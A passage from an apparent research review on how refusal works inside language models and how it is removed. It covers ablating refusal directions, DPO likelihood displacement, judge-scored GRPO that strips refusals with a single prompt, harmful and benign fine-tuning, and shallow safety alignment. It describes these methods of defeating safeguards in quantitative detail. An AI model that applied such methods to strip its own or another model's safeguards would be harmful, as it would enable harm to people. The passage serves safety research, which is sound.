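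Perpendicular directions may also not be independent because ablating one can affect the other in later layers. The ablation at first leaves an activation's position along the other direction unchanged, but the next layer calculates its output from the altered activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

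Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal more than random directions did, although each additional one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, as expected if they worked through different mechanisms. Prompts could also affect these directions without direct tampering with the model. Text optimised to suppress one of them did so and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time.

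Wollschläger and colleagues used the same example answers as targets in every search, which weakens the evidence for separate mechanisms. They had generated those answers by manipulating the original difference-of-averages direction, and they acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the results could be.

Removing one direction is often enough to stop refusal, even though refusal may have several mechanisms. One possible reason is that a model refuses when the combined signal from these mechanisms passes a threshold. For example, with signals of 4, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 5, the model refuses, but removing the largest signal leaves a total of 4, which is below the threshold. This is conjecture, but it would also explain why an instruction in a system prompt can restore refusals, since the instruction could strengthen the remaining signals.

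### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety, such as when a question is incomplete, requires an ability the model lacks, or assumes that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete questions or missing abilities.

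Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. Adding more of a direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The detailed comparison uses strengths at which the models refused almost everything, so differences in refusal rates would be hard to see, but Joad and colleagues also tested lower strengths and describe the same overall trade-off. The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The one for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that assume the model has a body led to reminders that it isn't human.

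Removing the directions revealed larger differences. In a pooled test, ablating the direction for core safety refusals stopped only 12.5% of Qwen's refusals, 14.1% of Llama's and 1.8% of Gemma's. Ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively.

Directions can differ this much and still share a component. Suppose each direction is an equal mix of a shared part and a part of its own, all at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in line with the typical values for Gemma. Ablating one direction removes only half of the shared part. Averaging all 11 keeps the shared part at full strength but shrinks each separate part to an eleventh, so ablating the average removes 11/12 (about 92%) of the shared part.

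Joad and colleagues found a structure of this sort using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some features appeared across many kinds of refusal and others in only one or a few, such as a feature for legal disclaimers in answers to requests for professional advice.

They also report that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained for the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled figures of 1.8% to 14.1%, which should have been much higher if safety refusals collapsed, because six of the 11 kinds concern safety or content policy. The result for the mixed direction doesn't depend on this point, and it held in all three models.

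### Recognising harm and refusing

If a model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, comparing the two sets of requests cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that separate the request from the answer. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request lay closer to harmless requests that the model accepted. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine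 similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a given request could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged. Only the harmfulness direction therefore changed whether the model classed the request as harmful.

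A reader objected to this interpretation in the discussion under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the work. The reader argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than refused it, so if the refusal direction produces "No", it may encode negative wording more than the act of declining. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes the direction's function, and that the direction appears to carry a fairly shallow signal for producing refusal words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in a small model, whose refusal direction broke down into several features. The feature that carried the causal effect produced the refusal's opening word.

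The question about harm has also given mixed results in other models. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an initial effect of 23% disappeared in a stricter test that matched the size of the change and compared it with random directions.

Measurements of the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions support the view that the two are separate, but the angle depends on the layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found cosines between them of at most 0.10 at every layer of one multilingual model. *HARC* (2026) found the directions close together in the middle layers of two models and furthest apart in late layers, with a similar structure across five model families.

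A small cosine does not show that refusal is unrelated to harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdrew an earlier conclusion of that kind because refusals of harmless requests containing alarming words had made the cosine misleadingly low. Once the test separated alarming words from real harm, refusal depended mainly on harm.

These findings are compatible if recognising harm is an earlier step that feeds into refusal. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests. Swapping the part that represented harm changed the tendency to refuse. Swapping more of the model's moral content as well changed its moral judgements much further but had almost no additional effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, a broad range of moral content affected refusal.

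Under this account, ablating the refusal direction can leave the model able to detect harm. That would fit Young's finding that edited models often generate a warning that a request is illegal or unethical and then carry it out. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal also largely survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests, and they propose using the signal to detect those requests.

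### Which parts of the original claim survive

The claim about intervention has held up best. In many chat models, removing a particular direction sharply reduces safety refusals, and adding it causes the model to refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues used the original direction as their baseline and found that it worked in most of their models, although its side effects were often too large in the Qwen 2.5 family. The mixed direction in the 11-kind study also shows that a single direction can suppress most refusals, even when the reasons for refusing vary.

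The claim that refusal is "mediated by a single direction" does not hold if it means that refusal has only one direction or one mechanism. The evidence against that includes the cones, the nearly independent directions, and the refusals that remained in Llama 2 when its system prompt was present. The study of 11 kinds of refusal also shows that a direction estimated from one kind may have little effect on the others. The refusal direction is also not simply the model's representation of harm, a possibility that Arditi and colleagues had left open.

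Removing refusal does not ensure a harmful answer. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take spoken input, ablation turned between none and 75% of refusals into harmful answers, depending on the model. It could make a compliant first word more likely without changing what followed.

The original paper also described the edit as surgical, and most of its ordinary benchmark scores changed very little. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that how surgical the edit is depends on the model. In OLMo-3, ablation lowered the refusal rate on the test requests from 0.25 to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. The refusal direction in that model came largely from later training, and its cosine similarity to the nearest counterpart in the base model was only 0.155. In Llama 3.1, ablation cut accuracy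 on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604, whereas removing random directions left it at about 0.747.

Where the models settle on an answer, the cosine between the refusal and moral judgement directions was 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.10 in OLMo-3, so the angle between them would not have predicted this damage. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference in damage to Llama 3.1 drawing on broad moral content and committing to a refusal at an earlier layer, so that removing the refusal direction also disturbs the calculations behind moral judgement.

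## Preference optimisation toward compliance

Preference optimisation changes a model through many small training steps, rather than in a single calculation as weight editing does. The training uses either ranked pairs of answers or a judge that scores the model's own answers.

### The loss for a ranked pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers often use to teach refusal, learns from fixed pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. For a request with a chosen answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, the loss is

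loss = −log σ(β*m*), where *m* = log[*Q*(*a*)/*P*(*a*)] − log[*Q*(*b*)/*P*(*b*)].

The terms are as follows:

- *P*(*a*) is the probability that the original model gives to the whole of answer *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the probability from the model in training. Their log-ratio is zero at the start and rises as *a* becomes more probable.
- The margin *m* is how far the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since training began.
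- β scales the margin. With a smaller β, the margin has to grow further before the loss becomes small.
- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1. Under the model of human choice behind DPO, this number is the probability that a person would prefer *a* to *b*.

Suppose β is 0.1. At the start of training the margin is 0, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. When the margin reaches 10, the scaled margin is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so in a 100-token answer a gain of only 0.1 per token is enough to produce a margin of 10.

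The updates also weaken as the margin grows, because each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−β*m*), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.27 at 10 and 0.05 at 30. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly or only narrowly gets right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

### The ranking decides what the model learns

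The loss treats a refusal like any other text, using only its probability, and has no term for harm. Training therefore makes the model refuse more or less often depending on whether refusals or compliant answers are labelled as chosen.

Some variants add information about safety. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe one called SafeDPO, in which each answer is labelled safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the method reverses the pair. But the person who trains the model also supplies the labels, so this offers no protection once the weights are public.

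Preference pairs that favour answering also have legitimate uses. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to reduce refusals of harmless requests, with the best results on requests close to the model's own boundary between safe and unsafe. However, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs meant only to reduce refusals of harmless requests raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 87%.

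### How training to refuse can reduce refusals

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. The margin is 10 if the log-probability of *a* rises by 4 and that of *b* falls by 6, but also if *a* falls by 5 and *b* falls by 15. In the second case both answers have lost probability, so other answers must have gained it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is harmless if the probability moves to answers that mean much the same as *a*, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

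They first showed this with one-word answers, by training small models on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo 1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The geometry of the model's final layer helps explain this result. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. A training step on the pair moves the activation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose these vectors are (3, 1) and (4, 0), where the first number represents negative meaning, and the vector for "Yes" is (−3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), so a step of that size changes the scores as follows:

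- "No": 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2.
- "Never": 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4.
- "Yes": (−3) × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 4.

The probability of "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but that of "Yes" has risen far more. The subtraction removed most of the negative meaning the two words share and left a direction that favours a positive answer.

Two refusals of the same request are also similar to each other. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They generated two answers to every request with each model and ranked refusals above other answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so they used a general-purpose scoring model to rank them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Refusal rates on new requests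 fell by similar amounts.

Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's activations to identify the pairs responsible for displacement. If *u* is the sum of the final-layer activations over the chosen answer and *v* is the sum over the rejected one, the score is *u*·*v* − *u*·*u*. When they trained models on groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs, models trained on higher-scoring groups showed more displacement. Similarity in wording between the two answers did not predict displacement.

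Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Training on a separate set of human-labelled pairs, whose answers were more distinct, also raised them. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, prevented the drop in refusals but increased them less than filtering did. The drop was therefore caused by the similarity of the answers in each pair. Training on pairs of two compliant answers also reduced refusals.

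Later work confirms that displacement is common but disputes simply treating it as a loss of safety. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts that displacement is linked to similar pairs and treats those pairs as a noisy signal. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds another explanation, the squeezing effect. Because probabilities must sum to 1, lowering the probability of an already very improbable answer moves probability mainly to whatever was already most likely. The chosen answer can therefore lose probability even when it doesn't resemble the rejected one.

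*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured this in a small model trained on general preference data. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85. A pair with those two drops has a margin of 14.45, so at β = 0.1 its loss would be only 0.21. Training would appear successful even though the chosen answer had become roughly 150,000 times less probable.

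Cherednichenko and Klypa found the same kind of decline without a loss of refusals. They trained eight families of base models to follow instructions and then ran DPO on them with a public set of safety preferences. The models became much safer, but they refused more harmless requests and their answers got worse. The missing probability had presumably gone to other refusals and cautious answers instead of harmful ones. Displacement can therefore make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the preference pairs and on what the model was already likely to write. In training toward compliance, making refusals less probable doesn't guarantee good answers in their place.

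### Learning from a judge's scores

The pairs are fixed while the model changes, so they may provide little information about the answers it has started to give. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model write new answers throughout training. In each cycle, the current model generates several answers to a request, a judge (usually another language model) scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more probable. If the judge gives higher scores to compliance, the model gradually stops refusing.

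Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is about 0.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6, so the update favours the last answer. If all four scored 0, the scores would provide no training signal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for safety training, where the signal fades as a model's answers become consistently safe. The same arithmetic applies to training toward compliance, so a model whose refusals all received identical scores would be hard to change this way.

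The two methods also need different data. DPO needs two answers to each request, and at least one must comply if the aim is to remove refusals. Judge-scored training needs only requests as data, because the model writes the answers, but it also requires a judge and enough computing power to generate and score text throughout training.

### Why limiting drift protects general ability

A judge that scores compliance doesn't measure whether the model can still do arithmetic. It may also give high scores to strange text unlike anything it was built to assess. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

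objective = average score − β × *D*(*Q*‖*P*),

where *D* is the KL divergence between the model in training and the original. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution for a single request. If answer *y* has score *s*(*y*), its best probability is proportional to

*P*(*y*) × *e*^(*s*(*y*)/β).

Suppose the original model refuses a request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, and the judge scores refusal 0 and compliance 1. The optimal compliance rate is 2.7% with β = 1 and 99.6% with β = 0.1. The penalty can therefore allow the model to go from almost always refusing to almost always complying.

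It still preserves much of how the model answers. Two compliant answers with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the original model. If the original was 1,000 times more likely to write a coherent answer than a garbled one with the same score, the new model is too. Without the penalty, any answer with the top score would be equally good, including garbled text that the judge scored highly by mistake. However, the formula applies to one request at a time, while a real model uses the same weights for every request, so a penalty measured on the training requests limits damage elsewhere only indirectly.

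Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this objective, so its loss contains the same trade-off, but the protection is less dependable in practice. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that changing β did not predictably control how far a DPO-trained model drifted, and that the quality of its answers collapsed at the lowest value they tried.

Reinforcement learning can also keep a model close to the original without an explicit penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost more of the model's earlier abilities.

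KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far training moved a model's predictions from the original ones, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained that network on the set of correct labels closest to its existing predictions, it forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended more on how far the predictions moved than on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning tends to move them less because it trains on answers the model already gives some of the time.

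In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for the removal of refusals rather than for ordinary tasks. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the same harmful requests with roughly equal computing. Supervised fine-tuning also had example answers to imitate, and they ran it at three strengths. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the trade-off. A classifier judged which answers to StrongREJECT's harmful requests were unsafe.

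| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Unsafe answers | Grade-school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 89.4% |
| Supervised, weakest | 30.0% | 87.6% |
| Supervised, medium | 65.5% | 33.2% |
| Supervised, strongest | 68.1% | 49.4% |
| Judge-scored | 78.6% | 89.2% |

Judge-scored training produced the most unsafe answers and barely reduced arithmetic performance. Part of the difference may come from the example answers, which the supervised versions were trained to copy regardless of quality. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. Even so, *Bait* (2026) lists several other recent studies that also found that reinforcement learning damaged safety more than supervised fine-tuning did.

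OpenAI obtained a similar result on a much larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, to estimate the risks of releasing it. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a difficult science test. They used OpenAI's own training systems, so the result shows what a well-equipped group could do.

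### Microsoft's single-prompt study

*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, February 2026), a Microsoft study, tested how little data this kind of training needs. It covered 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, including ordinary chat models and models trained to reason at length before answering. One version of the training used a set of harmful requests, and the other used a single, fairly mild one. Both used a KL penalty and a judge that favoured compliance.

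The researchers measured attack success on five safety tests and utility on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic, truthfulness and instruction following. They multiplied the attack success rate by the share of the original model's utility that the altered model retained. For comparison, they scored models that others had altered by directional ablation and ran a pruning method that removes parameters linked to safety.

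| Method | Mean score | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-scored, larger set of requests | 81% | 15 |
| Judge-scored, one request | 79% | 15 |
| Published ablated models | 69% | 15 |
| Pruning | 58% | 10 |

Judge-scored training usually kept a model's utility within a few per cent of the original model's, so the method's score mostly reflects how often the trained models complied. Its results also varied less from model to model than those of the other methods.

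Training on the single request increased compliance well beyond that request's subject. On a test with 44 categories of harmful or sensitive request, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 13% of requests before training and 93% after, when it complied with at least 60% in every category. This fits the evidence from weight editing that many kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism. The training may change more than refusal, since one altered model also rated harmful requests as less harmful.

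GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of zero on four of the five safety tests before training. GRPO needs differences in score between answers, and these could have arisen initially because a judge that gives graded scores can score one unsuccessful answer higher than another, or because the training request was milder than most of the test requests.

Russinovich and colleagues also applied the approach to an image generator. Training on one category of prompts raised the share of harmful images in that category from 56% to nearly 90%, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on other categories. They suggest that a language model already has the knowledge to answer most of the requests it refuses, whereas an image generator may never have learned to produce some kinds of harmful image.

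The study measures compliance more directly than competence. The judge did not check whether answers were correct, and *Fool's Gold* (2026) shows that answers a judge rates highly can be false. In its account of the work, Microsoft cautions that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments, and advises anyone who adapts a model to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### How fair the comparison was

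The gap between 79% and 69% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russinovich and colleagues adjusted their own training for each model family to avoid losing utility and stopped each run according to the judge's scores. For ablation, they used models that other people had already published. The makers of those models may have spent less effort on them or had different aims, and nobody adjusted the models for this combination of tests.

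Better ablation might have narrowed the gap, since Joad and colleagues' work on 11 kinds of refusal showed that the result depends heavily on the direction chosen. An average over published models is therefore weak evidence of how well weight editing could work if done with equal care.

Results for individual tests also complicate the ranking. These are the attack success rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Safety test | One-request training | Published ablated model |
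|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 93% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 91% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 46% | 18% |

The ablated model did better on three of the five tests, but the judge-scored version, trained on one request, had the higher average, 84% against 76%, because it led by a wide margin on the other two. A different selection of tests could have reversed the order of these two versions of the model. Their average utility was almost the same, though the judge-scored version lost more instruction following. Its score fell from 0.69 to 0.59, while the ablated model's fell to 0.66.

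The 58% figure for pruning is also an average over only ten of the fifteen models, because the available code did not support the other five. Part of the gap between pruning and the other methods could therefore reflect which models were missing. The version of judge-scored training that used more requests had an advantage on AdvBench, because its training requests came from a separate portion of that dataset.

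None of this affects the comparison between each model and its own original, which shows that training on one mild request can remove most refusals with little loss of measured utility. Researchers could rank judge-scored training above weight editing only after tuning both methods with similar effort, on the same models and under the same limit on lost ability.

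## Supervised fine-tuning on instruction data

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with written answers, so it needs no rankings or judge. Those answers largely determine whether the model becomes more or less likely to refuse.

### Imitating an answer one token at a time

For a request *x* and a written answer with tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the loss is

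loss = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub> … *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

Each *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the written answer, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. The model generates no text during this training. Even if its own answer would have opened with an apology, it predicts the second token from the request and the first token of the written answer.

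Suppose a model that normally refuses assigns a probability of 0.001 to the first token of a compliant answer and 0.5 to each later token, given the tokens before it. The first token adds 6.9 to the loss and each later token adds 0.69. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these token probabilities, so raising the first from 0.001 to 0.5 makes the answer 500 times more likely if the others stay the same.

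The loss has no term for correctness, so the model learns to copy mistakes in the training data. Unlike the preference methods, the loss also has no penalty for moving away from the original model, though shorter training or LoRA can limit the drift.

### Harmful, filtered and ordinary data

Harmful demonstrations pair harmful requests with answers that comply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that training on a small number of them removed refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

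| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models generalised from a handful of examples to many kinds of harmful request. Both models are now obsolete, but later work has repeated two of the study's findings on newer ones. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removes most refusals, and fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken them by accident.

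Refusal-filtered data lies between these two. Public instruction data often comes from other chat models and can contain their refusals, which a new model would learn to imitate. Filtering removes those answers before training. The result should depend on the starting model. A base model refuses little, and filtered data gives it no examples of refusal to learn from. A chat model already refuses, so training on filtered data has to weaken that behaviour without examples of complying with the requests it would refuse.

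Few experiments isolate the effect of filtering refusals out of the data, but tests that add refusals suggest that it matters. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 250 to 1,000 refusals to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8% to around 20%. Refusals left in a dataset by mistake would presumably have a similar effect.

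### How ordinary training weakens refusal

More recent models can lose their refusals to ordinary data even faster. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two chat models on random samples of Alpaca that contained neither harmful material nor refusals. These are the shares of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers:

| Model and method | Original | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
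|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples did not make the models less safe, and it made Llama slightly safer. LoRA's protection weakened as the data grew, especially for Llama. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss of safety either. In a version of Llama first trained on 256 more refusals, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% before the ordinary training to 85.7% afterwards, which was higher than the standard model's rate.

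Fine-tuning damaged Llama's general ability considerably, although Guo and colleagues describe such damage as mild by comparison. Training all the weights on 100 examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop of about a fifth. Qwen's score fell by only 6%. Someone who wanted a useful model without refusals would have little reason to choose the altered Llama.

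How much safety a model loses by accident during fine-tuning varies with the task and the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three narrow tasks. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, to 15.4% after database queries and to 3.3% after grade-school arithmetic. A Gemma model of similar size never exceeded 2.9%. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same arithmetic problems substantially weakened refusal in newer Gemma and Llama models, though less than training on harmful data did. In the 2023 study, larger training steps also tended to cause more damage, so results from different studies are hard to compare unless their training settings match.

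One explanation is that a few examples in the ordinary data push the weights against safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. Training on them still raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. Conflicting examples therefore worsen the loss of safety, but it also occurs without them.

Their explanation is that ordinary training breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for refusal words and compliance words. After this training, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and finished higher. They also measured how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in its weights. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity grew 11.2-fold, while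 the same measure for science questions grew 1.2-fold.

The model was easy to repair, which supports this account. After training on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. So few examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch what counts as harmful.

In another test, they copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage lay. The model computes its next-token probabilities almost directly from that activation, so copying it would restore most of the preference regardless of which layers were damaged. Copying activations from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the damaged model's later layers processed the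 signal differently.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to the path that training takes through the space of possible weights. It accepts that the first updates may avoid the weights that matter for safety, but argues that the curvature of the training loss then bends training towards them. It derives that, under certain conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies that loss by 16. Llama's LoRA results resemble this pattern, with a slow start and a later rise, but the results from training all the weights do not, since the damage was already at its peak after 100 examples.

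*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible causes, including that the new data is similar to the original safety data, and that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining because pretraining used so much more data. Several of these causes could operate at once.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

According to the shallow-alignment explanation of Qi and colleagues (2024), safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. In the earlier arithmetic example, a harmful answer would be improbable because its first token had a probability of 0.001, while every later token still had a probability of 0.5.

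Several kinds of evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma support this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening was enough to make base models seem safe. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests when it answered freely, but to only 2.1% when its answer was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have evidently learned from pretraining that text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to help.

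When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. The KL divergence between the chat models and their base models, measured token by token along harmful answers, was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples in the same study, the first tokens of the answers had the highest loss, received the largest updates and moved furthest from their original probabilities. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Perhaps so little training is enough because removing refusal mostly means changing how answers begin.

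A further experiment tested whether the first tokens caused the change. The researchers repeated the training with a penalty for changing token probabilities, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The rate of harmful answers was 4.6% for Llama and 1.9% for Gemma, compared with 88.9% and 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Preserving the opening tokens was therefore enough to keep most answers safe. The penalty offers no protection for an open-weight model, because whoever trains the model can leave it out.

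### Why safety training stops early

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer, so supervised training includes no examples of recovering from a bad start. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds an explanation based on the loss. After "I cannot help with", even a base model can predict much of what follows. Raising the probability of a token that is already likely changes the weights very little, so most of the learning goes into the tokens that start the refusal. The paper proves an upper bound on the updates for later tokens, which is small if the base model's probability for each of them is close to 1. In two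 Llama base models, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the bound doesn't restrict the updates, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a different asymmetry, between early and late tokens. The model uses early tokens when it predicts every later one, so their computations receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while those at the last token receive a gradient only from its own term.

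### Limits of the shallow account

Shallow safety training doesn't fully explain why harmful fine-tuning works, because deeper safety training doesn't stop it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to refusing after a harmful start. When they began its answers with five harmful tokens, it continued only 2.8% of them, down from 42.1%. It also kept more of its safety behaviour under ordinary fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still removed that behaviour, although in several cases less completely than before. Training all of a model's weights on whole answers can change later tokens as well as early ones.

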